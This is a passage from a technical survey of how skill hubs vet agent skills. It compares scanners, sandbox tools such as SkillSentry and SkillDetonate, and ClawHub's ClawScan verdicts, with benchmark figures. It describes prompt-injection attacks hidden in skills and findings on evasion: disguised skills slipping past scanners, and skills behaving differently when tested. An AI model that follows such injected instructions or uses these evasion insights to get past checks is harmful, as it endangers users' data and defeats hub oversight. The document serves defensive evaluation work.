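In tests, skill-scanner blocked 71 of 591 harmless skills (12.0%) when it used rules alone. Adding a language model raised its recall from 36.1% to at least 88.1%, but it then blocked between 98 and 105 harmless skills, depending on the model. At least 71 of these were mistakes that no model could have prevented.

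SkillSpector's false positive rate was 17.3% with rules alone. Adding a model lowered it to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 and 10.3% with DeepSeek-V4, but raised it to 22.2% with GPT-5.4. In 109 cases across the three models, SkillSpector passed a malicious skill that its rules alone would have blocked.

Combining the results of separate tools works less well. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for malicious software packages and six prompt injection filters, none of them made for scanning skills. Most either flagged or missed nearly everything. The researchers then paired package scanners with injection filters. When they blocked a skill if either tool flagged it, several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. When they required both tools to flag it, some pairs raised almost no false alarms but caught at most 5% of malicious skills. Adding these tools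 to a good skill scanner also helped little, with AI-Infra-Guard's F1 rising from 0.856 to 0.859 in the best case.

Guo and colleagues argue that a tool that scans only the code or only the prose cannot determine whether the two together fit the skill's advertised task.

### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of scanners in November 2026. They tested all four scanners that hubs use and whose code was available, plus two made by the community, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Four of the six can use a language model, and the researchers ran each with the downloadable models Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The costs are estimates based on the models' public prices.

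| Scanner | Hubs that use it | Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Seconds per skill | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | ClawHub | None | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.139 | 0.05 | No model cost |
| skillscan-security | None | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 | 25 | No model cost |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | skillmd.com | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 | 4 | No model cost |
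| skill-scanner | skillmd.com | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 | 69 | $0.0004 |
| skill-scanner | skillmd.com | DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% | 0.914 | 69 | $0.0013 |
| skill-scanner | skillmd.com | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 0.885 | 22 | $0.031 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, skillmd.com | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 | 1 | No model cost |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, skillmd.com | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 0.793 | 160 | $0.0032 |
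| SkillSpector | ClawHub, skillmd.com | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.890 | 134 | $0.010 |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, skillmd.com | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 | 21 | $0.162 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 0.891 | 116 | $0.0047 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.864 | 271 | $0.017 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 | 110 | $0.553 |
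| skill-vetter | None | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 | 78 | $0.0012 |
| skill-vetter | None | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | 0.938 | 137 | $0.0072 |
| skill-vetter | None | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 0.879 | 70 | $0.506 |

The scanner skill-vetter, run with Qwen3.6, had the best overall result, missing 62 malicious skills and wrongly blocking 37 harmless ones, but no hub in the study uses that scanner. The best scanner that hubs use was skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, which missed only 43 malicious skills but blocked 105 harmless ones. The hubs may run their scanners with different models or settings, so these figures do not measure the hubs themselves.

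Spending more did not improve results. The cost of skill-vetter rose from about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6 to 51 cents with GPT-5.4, while its F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.879. Among the 12 combinations that used a language model, those that took more tokens or time tended to score slightly worse.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the cost of model use, which is small even for a large hub. Scanning the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues crawled from ClawHub would cost about $100 with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, or about $43,000 with GPT-5.4. If 0.3% of those skills were malicious, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would catch about 237 of 255 but also flag about 5,300 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. This estimate assumes that the error rates from the test would hold on the hub. ClawHub's published reports point to a similar problem, since SkillSpector advises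 against installing 45.8% of the skills it has analysed there.

Language-model scanners can also give different verdicts from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran the four scanners three times each with Qwen3.6 and found that overall F1 scores barely changed, but individual verdicts changed much more. On the skills that Liu and colleagues collected from real hubs, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64% of skills, SkillSpector on 57%, skill-vetter on 33% and skill-scanner on 16%. Verdicts were steadier on most other collections, but an honest author could still upload the same files twice and have them pass once and fail once.

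### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues examined up to three findings behind each false alarm and sorted 2,790 findings by cause:

| What the scanner objected to | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials, settings or other local data | 1,016 | 36% |
| Code that an attacker might be able to exploit | 522 | 19% |
| A mismatch between description and behaviour | 345 | 12% |
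| Wording that resembles a prompt injection | 284 | 10% |
| Installing software or running outside code | 261 | 9% |
| Content the scanner could not fully inspect | 175 | 6% |
| Content that conflicts with the model's safety policies | 90 | 3% |
| Risky dependencies | 77 | 3% |
| Hidden or scrambled content | 20 | Under 1% |

The most common mistake was treating ordinary credential use as theft. Nearly half of the findings in the first row concerned normal dealings with a service. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls for the user because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued it. Another 39% concerned routine local work, such as reading a settings file.

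In 54% of the code warnings, the suspicious operation used only local inputs, such as a file on the user's computer, and the scanner had not shown that an attacker could control them. In another 45%, the scanner had misread the material, for instance by treating an example in the documentation as a command that would run. In the remaining 1%, outside input could reach an unsafe operation, but even these cases were signs of careless programming rather than malice.

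Instructions to an agent usually sound like orders, which makes prompt injection hard to recognise by tone. One harmless skill contained an instruction to continue to the next phase without asking the user. It was meant to keep an automated process moving, but a scanner flagged it as an attempt to avoid permission checks.

Some scanners also counted their own inability to inspect a skill fully as evidence against it. One of skill-scanner's rules rates incomplete inspection as a severe problem, which is enough to block a skill. Yang and colleagues recommend recording incomplete inspection as uncertainty. A hub that did so could send the skill to a human reviewer without calling it malicious.

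### Why scanners pass malicious skills

Rule-based scanners and language-model scanners miss attacks for different reasons. Yang and colleagues examined why rule-based scanners missed attacks in 1,912 cases, counting a skill again each time a scanner missed it. In 1,120 cases, no rule matched the harmful behaviour, and in 482 the attack was written in ordinary language. In only the remaining 310, the scanner detected the attack but rated it too low to block.

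The language-model scanners found the harmful content in 934 of 1,197 misses (78%) but failed to act on it. Sometimes they rated its severity too low, as in 203 misses by SkillSpector and 119 by skill-scanner. In other cases a later step discarded the finding, as happened with 324 findings in AI-Infra-Guard and 151 in skill-vetter.

A better scanner would have to avoid the reasoning behind these dismissals. In 92 of its 151 dismissals, skill-vetter recognised malicious instructions but let them pass because the package contained no code to carry them out, even though an agent or a user may follow them. In 20 cases it treated manipulated answers as a matter of quality, in 20 it saw no direct harm, and in 19 it told users to fix the problem before installing the skill but did not block it. AI-Infra-Guard gave similar reasons, but also dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope and 29 without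 explanation.

Raising the severity of every warning would not solve the problem, because harmless skills trigger the same warnings. For example, skillscan-security's warning about undeclared network access appeared on 48% of malicious skills and 29% of harmless ones, so a hub that blocked every skill with this warning would reject many harmless skills.

Yang and colleagues tried changing the instructions instead. They told skill-vetter not to use any of the four reasons above to excuse an attack it had already identified, and to require evidence before treating ordinary behaviour as malicious. They tested both versions on new skills with each of the three models. With GPT-5.4 on skills from MalSkillBench, the collection by Guo and colleagues, the new instructions cut false alarms from about 66 to 9 of 150 harmless skills and raised F1 from 0.784 to 0.950. Average F1 improved in eight of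 the nine combinations of model and collection.

The exception matters for a hub tempted by the cheapest option. The researchers had not used the SkillSafetyBench collection when they studied the errors. On it, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, the winner of the main comparison, missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills with its original instructions and 114 with the new ones. With GPT-5.4, it missed 52 with the original instructions and 32 with the new ones. Qwen3.6, the cheaper model, did better than GPT-5.4 on the main collections but much worse on this one.

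Attackers also adapt their skills to get past the scanners, and tests on existing collections do not capture this. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits tested whether specially made samples could get past the scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) attributes the weaknesses the test exposed to the limits of current scanning rather than to especially sophisticated attacks.

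### Different tests, different rankings

Guo and colleagues ran nine scanners in 12 configurations on all of MalSkillBench, which has 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated, and 4,000 harmless skills. A scanner that combines rules with a language model, made by the software company Sentry, had the highest F1 (0.886). It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 (23%) of the harmless ones.

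Most scanners did worse on injected instructions than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks in code but 75% of those in instructions. Cisco's skill-scanner with a language model caught 97% and 83%. Both scanners were weakest on skills that secretly slant an agent's answers, catching 36% and 32% of them. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of attacks in instructions, and its main weakness was false alarms. Guo and colleagues' detailed results therefore do not support the claim in their summary that even the strongest scanner collapses on injected instructions.

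The ranking changed when the researchers counted only the 703 real malicious skills:

| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall, 703 real skills | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner (Cisco) with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Agent Scan (Snyk) | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

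VirusTotal moved from last of these four to second because most of the real skills deliver malware, which it detects well. If attackers keep delivering malware, VirusTotal will be very useful to a hub, and it causes honest authors almost no trouble. If they switch to injected instructions, it will miss most attacks. The row for Agent Scan is also useful because skills.sh uses this scanner. Yang and colleagues could not include Agent Scan or the other two scanners on that hub because all three run as closed remote services.

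The same scanner can perform very differently in different tests. Using only its rules, without a language model, SkillSpector caught 52% of malicious skills in the tests by Yang and colleagues, 10.5% in the main test by Huang and colleagues, and none from the three held-back sources in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Cisco's scanner, also without a language model, caught 2.5% in that last test. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only the main instruction text, so any rules for separate scripts had nothing to match. Their result is weak evidence of how the scanners would handle complete packages, but it shows how much they depend on finding suspicious code.

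F1 can hide these differences. One injection filter that Guo and colleagues tested flagged all 7,944 skills, which makes it useless, yet its F1 was 0.664, compared with 0.355 for VirusTotal. *SkillGate* (2026) instead recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes (correct and incorrect flags, correct and incorrect passes) and so gives no credit for flagging everything.

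The highest published scores come from SkillTrustBench, a benchmark that Tencent Zhuque Lab, the maker of AI-Infra-Guard, created with a university research group. They built its 5,520 test cases, which cover nine types of threat, from 62,652 real skills, in part by inserting attacks. Yang, Zheng and colleagues report that AI-Infra-Guard reached an F1 of 0.985 on the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.984 with GLM 5.1.

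These scores are not directly comparable with the others. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, they cover a fixed subset of 556 cases: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. The "loose" scoring counts suspicious cases as malicious and gives the scanner credit for either verdict. The top score corresponds to missing one of 390 risky skills and flagging 11 of 166 normal ones. That is a strong result, but 70% of the cases are risky, which raises precision and F1 well above what the scanner would achieve on a hub.

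Both teams ran the scanner with DeepSeek-V4, which allows a closer comparison. AI-Infra-Guard's makers report an F1 of 0.974 with this model, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.933 on a sample of 300 skills from SkillTrustBench, half of them malicious and none suspicious. The different mix of cases explains part of the gap. If 70% of Yang and colleagues' sample had been malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would have given an F1 of about 0.95. The two teams may also have used different versions of the scanner.

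The scanner's performance dropped more on other collections. With DeepSeek-V4, its F1 was 0.864 across all seven collections but only 0.159 on the real skills from Liu and colleagues, because it caught fewer than one in ten of the malicious ones. That collection is unusually hard because earlier researchers had labelled all of its harmless skills malicious.

The leaderboard may also contain a labelling error. It lists DeepSeek-V4 first, with exactly the figures that Yang, Zheng and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.6, so a hub should not choose a model based on that ranking alone.

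Results from other teams on SkillTrustBench also vary widely, especially in false alarms. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports 95% recall and a 7% false positive rate for its own scanner on the full benchmark. Tencent Zhuque Lab measured a 24% false positive rate for Cisco's scanner, using DeepSeek-V4. *SkillSentry* (2026) found false positive rates of 43% to 54% for scanners that use language models or agents, compared with 4% for its own tool, which runs each skill and checks what it does.

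## Running the submission in a sandbox

Reading a submission's files can show what it might do, but some behaviour appears only when an agent follows the instructions in them. The agent chooses its own commands, may download further instructions, and may reach a harmful step only if a particular file or password is present. A hub can observe this behaviour by installing the submission in a sandbox, giving an agent a task and recording what happens.

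One skill was described as deleting its temporary files only after the user confirmed. A language-model scanner read the package and accepted that description. *SkillSentry*, which both reads and runs skills, put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the skill twice without confirming anything. The skill deleted the files both times. A careful reader could have noticed that the script never asks for confirmation, but the test showed the deletion directly.

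### The steps of a sandbox check

Research systems differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps, which the spreadsheet skill can illustrate.

The hub first installs an agent and the submitted skill on an isolated machine. It adds things an attacker would want, such as a file of fake passwords, and usually blocks outgoing traffic so that a malicious skill cannot harm anyone else. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) used fake credentials and a unique marker to reproduce 40 suspected flaws. It counted a flaw as exploited only when the marker reached a stand-in for the attacker's server or appeared in the program's output.

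The hub then gives the agent a task that should trigger the skill, such as "Summarise sales.csv". One ordinary task may not reach a harmful step that runs only under certain conditions, so *SkillSentry* reads the package first and writes a separate test for each suspicious passage. It creates only the file, password or service response that the passage needs.

While the agent works, monitoring software records which files it opens or changes, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. Much of this information comes from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it uses a file or the network. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox for skills, which also records the language model's actions and decrypts traffic to look for stolen data.

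Finally, the hub compares the record with the declared purpose. The spreadsheet skill should open one file and run Python, and it might contact a package site to install pandas. Sending the file to an unknown server would fall outside that purpose.

The hub also has to establish that the skill caused the behaviour, because agents do a lot without it. When Pandey and colleagues ran some of their tasks without the skill, the agent used a shell and read environment settings every time. *SkillSentry* runs each task four times, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one that contains the decoy. It reports a violation only if the skill led to a completed action that the advertised task does not need. If a run never reaches the suspicious behaviour, *SkillSentry* reports the test as unresolved instead of marking the skill safe.

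These precautions mainly prevent false alarms. The tool's false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% without the comparison runs, and to 34% without the requirement for proof that an action had finished. The percentages suggest that these variants ran on only about 25 harmless skills per collection, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

### Guided and unguided runs

A sandbox finds much less if the hub gives each skill an ordinary task and waits for something bad to happen. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 listings, without first filtering for suspicious ones. Half of the listings could use a shell, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. A language model judging the recordings flagged 44 listings as threats, while reading the files flagged 303, and the two methods agreed on only 11. The 33 that only the sandbox flagged are weak evidence that reading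 the files missed attacks, because the sandbox reported just three kinds of threat and the researchers already knew that two of them produce false alarms. In three runs, the agent tried to send data out in what the researchers classed as theft.

The results for *SkillSentry* support the same conclusion. When the tool could not use the package's files to choose its tests, it caught 8% of the malicious skills in one collection and 4% in another, compared with 96% and 95% for the full version. The 8% and 4% appear to be two skills and one skill out of 25, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A hub therefore needs to read a submission's files to decide what to test.

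However, running skills does not always catch more malicious ones than reading them does. On MalSkillBench, the scanner skill-vetter caught 98.7% of malicious skills with a 3.9% false positive rate, while *SkillSentry* caught 94.7% with a 2.3% rate. *SkillSentry*'s larger advantage was its low false positive rate on SkillTrustBench, mentioned earlier.

### How MalSkillBench confirmed its attacks

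Guo and colleagues used a sandbox to confirm that the malicious skills they generated for MalSkillBench worked. They installed each one alongside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised, harmless purpose. They then recorded its file, process and network activity for up to six minutes.

Each skill came with a list of expected signs of its intended behaviour, such as the address of a server it should contact. A skill passed if at least one sign appeared in the record, or if a language model reviewing the evidence gave at least 70% confidence that the intended behaviour had occurred. If a skill failed, the generator received an explanation and rewrote the skill, up to three times.

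| Where the attack was | Generated | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Split between code and instructions | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| Instructions only | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |

Attacks in code were easier to confirm because they leave traces, and a typical confirmed one matched seven of the expected signs. An instruction that changes the agent's role or slants its answers may leave no trace in the system calls, so the verdict depends on how a language model interprets the agent's reply. Of the injected instructions that told the agent to take a concrete action, such as stealing files, 88.2% were confirmed, compared with 72.0% of those that targeted its reasoning or answers.

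The share of instruction attacks that succeeded must be lower than 75.8%, because Guo and colleagues also counted cases in which the agent recognised the injected instruction and refused to follow it. Counting refusals is reasonable for building a test collection, since a refusal shows that the skill contains an attack. A hub would probably confirm fewer attacks than the researchers did, because it would not have a list of expected signs and could not ask an attacker to rewrite a skill that failed to work.

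### SkillDetonate: following labelled data

A record that a skill read a password and used the network does not prove that the skill sent the password anywhere. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a sandbox that tracks the data itself.

In SkillDetonate, when the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, the sandbox returns a unique label in place of the contents. It then tracks the label through files, programs and the text the agent reads and writes. If a program reads labelled data, the sandbox treats every file the program later writes as labelled too, so it can still track the data after a change of format. If the skill writes new instructions while running, the sandbox gives those to the agent as well.

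A skill fails if labelled data reaches a server outside an approved list, or if the skill writes outside approved folders or installs or runs programs from untrusted sources. Tracking the labelled data mainly reduces false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in a synthetic test and 87% of real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, with a false positive rate of about 2%. The researchers tested only 622 of the 703 real skills, leaving out those whose attacks they could not reproduce on a single Linux machine. If the other 81 counted as misses, the detection rate for the real skills in their original form would be about 78%. The false positive rate is based on only three false alarms among 150 harmless test skills, which were three versions each of 50 skills.

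Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the real malicious skills in their original form, compared with 87.6% for SkillDetonate. But the same team found that disguised malicious skills got past each of eight install-time scanners more than 90% of the time. SkillDetonate caught between 84% and 91% of the real skills whether or not they were disguised.

On a large hub, most of SkillDetonate's warnings would still be false alarms. About 12% of them would be correct on ClawHub, based on the earlier estimate that gave 4% for the best scanner.

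### Combining sandbox evidence with scanning

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) combines three kinds of analysis. The method first searches a skill's files using 58,674 rules. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 then tries the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. Finally, a group of language-model agents weighs the evidence and gives a verdict.

The sandbox agent is instructed to do only safe, local work with dummy data. When it meets a dangerous step, it skips the step and records what it skipped and why, so an attack can leave evidence even when the agent refuses to carry it out. The system counts a skipped step as strong evidence only if it can trace the step to the skill's own files, because the agent's statement that it refused to send passwords does not prove that the skill asked for them.

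The researchers tested four versions on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Only the evidence that the final group of agents received differed:

| Evidence | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 68% | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Contents and rule matches | 35% | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 79% | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 85% | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

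The sandbox record helped most, catching more malicious skills and reducing false alarms. Rule matches alone led the agents to approve most malicious skills, but they helped when the agents also had the sandbox record. Cisco's scanner with a language model had the same recall as the full system but flagged 40 harmless skills. The scanner used a much smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the full system's improvement came from its design.

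The test was also small, and its skills came from the same sources as the ones the researchers used for development. Scanners have raised many more false alarms on skills from unfamiliar sources, and this system may too.

A good sandbox record does not guarantee a correct verdict. In one false alarm, a research skill told users to install a tool by downloading and running a script, and it sent an access key to the service the key was for. Its sandbox score was below the threshold for malice, but the agents still declared it malicious.

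### Testing whole agents

An agent can have flaws in its control program, its tools or the way they work together. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) presents a tool that looks for these flaws and then runs the agent to confirm them.

AgentLens first reads the agent's code and settings, then maps its components and how they pass data to one another. It marks known types of weakness on the map, along with any safeguards. It then looks for paths from something an outsider can influence, such as an uploaded document, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For each path, a language model writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns that should trigger the flaw. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks whether the agent breaks a security rule.

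AgentLens tried 70 paths across five popular open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 flaws, 12 of which now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. One of the agents, Aider, would fetch a web address without checking whether it pointed to an internal system. Audits took about 40 minutes on average. In Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 flaws. An earlier tool that tests agents by running them found three, and one that only reads their code found none.

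In a separate test on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms, while the same language model on its own found at most two. The model may have seen reports of these flaws during training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that this was not the main reason for the tool's success.

AgentLens looks for mistakes that an outsider could exploit, on the assumption that a trusted person, typically one of the agent's maintainers, is running the audit. Lv and colleagues did not test it on agents built to attack users. A hub could use it to find risky agents, but its 75% recall is weak evidence of how well it would find malicious ones.

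### What a sandbox can miss

A sandbox can observe only what happens during the run. Ji and colleagues examined every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed. A few ran past the 15-minute limit, but in most cases the agent had read the harmful instruction and not followed it. A cautious agent can therefore make a malicious skill look harmless, even though a user's agent might follow the instruction.

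A sandbox run can miss code that no other file refers to. Pandey and colleagues found a group of listings with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's settings. No other file in these packages mentions the script, so the sandbox agent never ran it, though someone reading the files could have found it.

Ji and colleagues suggest several runs with different requests, more realistic environments, and an agent trained to carry out every instruction. These measures would reveal more, but a skill may still behave differently when it detects a test, and no sandbox can guarantee that every behavior will appear. Results can also vary between runs. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings with both file analysis and a sandbox run, 84% received the same verdict.

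Submissions that need an account or outside service are hard to test in a sandbox. Some malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed did nothing because they lacked a working server, access key or account. An honest skill that connects to a paid accounting service would also fail in a sandbox, so the failure is not evidence about its safety. *SkillSentry* uses a language model to imitate missing services, but the imitation may differ from the real service in a way that affects the result. A hub could ask authors for test accounts, but this would create extra work for honest authors.

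Agents that run on the publisher's own servers are the hardest to test, because the hub sees only their replies. AgentLens does not work without the source code. A hub could include fake passwords in its requests and watch for anyone trying to use them, but this would not catch a publisher who kept the data without using it.

### The cost of running every submission

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill. At that speed, checking ClawHub's 85,130 skills once would take one sandbox about 150 days, or 100 sandboxes a day and a half. SkillsMP's 4 million skill files would take one sandbox more than 19 years.

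New submissions are more manageable. Guo and colleagues cite more than 500 a day on major platforms, and one sandbox running SkillDetonate could test 500 in about 21 hours. *SkillSentry* is slightly faster, at up to two minutes per skill, but uses about 14 times as many tokens. Testing 500 whole agents a day with AgentLens would take about 14 sandboxes, though public hubs receive far fewer agents than skills.

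A hub can save time by running only the submissions that a scanner finds suspicious, as Liu and colleagues did with 4.4% of their collection. If a scanner flagged the same share of ClawHub, SkillDetonate could check the flagged skills in one sandbox in less than a week. But a malicious skill that gets past the scanner never reaches the sandbox.

The hub could instead choose which skills to sandbox by what they can do. Only 397 of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues examined could both reach credentials and send data over the network. The researchers suggest reviewing these listings by hand, but a hub could also run them in a sandbox. This would catch some skills that look harmless to a scanner, but it would miss attacks that need neither credentials nor a network, such as deleting the user's files.

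## Deciding whether to list, warn or block

Once scanners and sandboxes have produced their findings, the hub has to decide whether to publish the submission, publish it with a warning, block it, or hold it for human review. The best evidence on this decision comes from ClawHub, which has released its verdicts on 67,453 skills, though the figures may not apply to whole agents.

### ClawHub's path from scan to verdict

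ClawHub's first rules date from 7 February 2026, when OpenClaw announced VirusTotal scans after the ClawHavoc attack. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, added a warning to those rated suspicious but left them available, and immediately blocked downloads of those rated malicious.

By June, a model that weighs the results of several scanners had taken over the decision. OpenClaw says three scanners (VirusTotal, ClawHub's own static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector) examine each new version of a skill. An OpenAI Codex agent then reads their output, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. This system, called ClawScan, runs before a skill enters the catalogue, whereas the February scan ran after publication. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and can't block a skill by themselves. One skill had 173 of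 these findings, and ClawScan rated it suspicious, not malicious.

| Verdict | Skills, 31 May 2026 | What happens to the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | Appears without a warning |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | Stays up with a warning, and users can still install it |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | ClawHub blocks the download |

These effects have changed little since February. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* documentation, the installer does not install malicious or blocked skills. If the audit recommends a review, the installer prints a link to the audit and continues installing. Skills from official publishers skip the check.

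The scanners behind the verdict have changed more. In July, the production settings in OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) included only SkillSpector and the static rules, and GPT-5.5 gave the verdict. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page now lists SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's own risk analysis. An earlier copy also listed VirusTotal. The May figures therefore describe a pipeline that ClawHub has since changed.

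The current audit page also shows a skill's risk level and audit status separately, where a single verdict would combine them. The risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the skill has if the user runs it as intended. The audit status (pass, review, warn or malicious) is guidance on how the user should react. For instance, a skill that publishes posts from the user's account might show "review" with medium risk because it does what it claims but can act in the user's name.

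### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on the latest public version of each skill as of 31 May 2026. They counted a rating of suspicious or malicious as a flag, and a missing or failed scan as no flag.

| | All skills | Clean verdict | Suspicious verdict | Malicious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | 67,453 | 41,743 | 25,504 | 206 |
| VirusTotal flagged | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
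| Static rules flagged | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector flagged | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| No scanner flagged | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the hub. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 by all three. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

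The scanners disagree less than these numbers suggest. SkillSpector flags so many skills that most of its flags could not overlap with those of the other two. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. It also flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, compared with about 49% expected by chance. VirusTotal and the static rules, however, share few findings. VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the static rules flagged, compared with 8% expected by chance.

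### Why the scanners disagree

The scanners examine different parts of a skill. VirusTotal looks for known malware, but only 10% of the skills in the dataset include code files, so it often has little to find. The static rules search for dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted sources of software. SkillSpector checks a skill's instructions and the access it needs, and flags skills that have a lot of power or don't disclose it.

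VirusTotal alone may flag a fake installer with harmless-looking instructions, while SkillSpector alone may flag a legitimate automation skill with broad access. Scanners can also disagree on a single malicious file. In OpenClaw's example output for ClawScan, Cisco's scanner reported nothing on a malicious spreadsheet skill made by Trail of Bits, while SkillSpector advised caution.

Some of SkillSpector's warnings are much more useful than others. Its warning about dangerous code execution appeared on 5.2% of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious and 0.7% of those it rated clean. Its data theft warning barely separated the two groups, at 3.9% and 2.9%. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises email and sends the result to a channel the user has chosen. The skill moves private data, but the user installed it for that purpose.

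SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners inspecting different parts of a skill, since the evidence of malware is usually in the code or the publisher's history. The study also counts the 1,247 skills for which SkillSpector had no usable result as not flagged, so some of the other 192 may be skills that it never finished scanning.

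### A verdict from a model

ClawScan's verdicts often differ from the scanners' results. In May it cleared 15,273 skills that at least one scanner had flagged, and it marked as suspicious or malicious 5,383 that no scanner had flagged. The second group includes 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts (24.3%), and Koc and colleagues attribute those 50 to the skill's origin, its metadata and the moderation record.

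It is unknown whether ClawScan was right in these cases. GPT-5.5 gave 99.6% of the verdicts and smaller OpenAI models gave the rest. The models reported high confidence in 87.1% of all cases, but nobody has checked that confidence against human decisions. People had independently confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but Koc and colleagues did not release those labels. They describe the automated verdicts as a "silver standard". Nearly all of the catalogue was rated either clean or suspicious, and a different model could separate those two categories differently.

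Agreement between ClawScan and SkillSpector is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both rely on language models, so they may make the same mistakes, and ClawScan receives SkillSpector's findings before it produces its verdict.

The study measured how often the scanners agreed, not how often they were correct, so it can't show that several scanners and a judge work better than any single scanner, as OpenClaw's page for ClawScan claims it does. A comparison on skills with known labels could settle the question. OpenClaw's maintainers test changes to ClawHub's settings on the public leaderboard subset of SkillTrustBench, but it has only 166 normal skills, too few to measure a false positive rate below about 1%.

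### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 submissions and scans them with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, the best combination in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues. It caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

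precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to four base rates from the earlier estimates. The 12% is the share that Koi found during the ClawHavoc attack. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a person needs ten minutes to check each flag.

| Base rate | Malicious | Caught | Missed | Harmless but flagged | All flags | Correct flags | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
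| 0.1% | 100 | 93 | 7 | 6,294 | 6,387 | 1.5% | 1,060 hours |
| 0.3% | 300 | 279 | 21 | 6,281 | 6,560 | 4.3% | 1,090 hours |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,860 | 140 | 6,174 | 8,034 | 23% | 1,340 hours |
| 12% | 12,000 | 11,160 | 840 | 5,544 | 16,704 | 67% | 2,780 hours |

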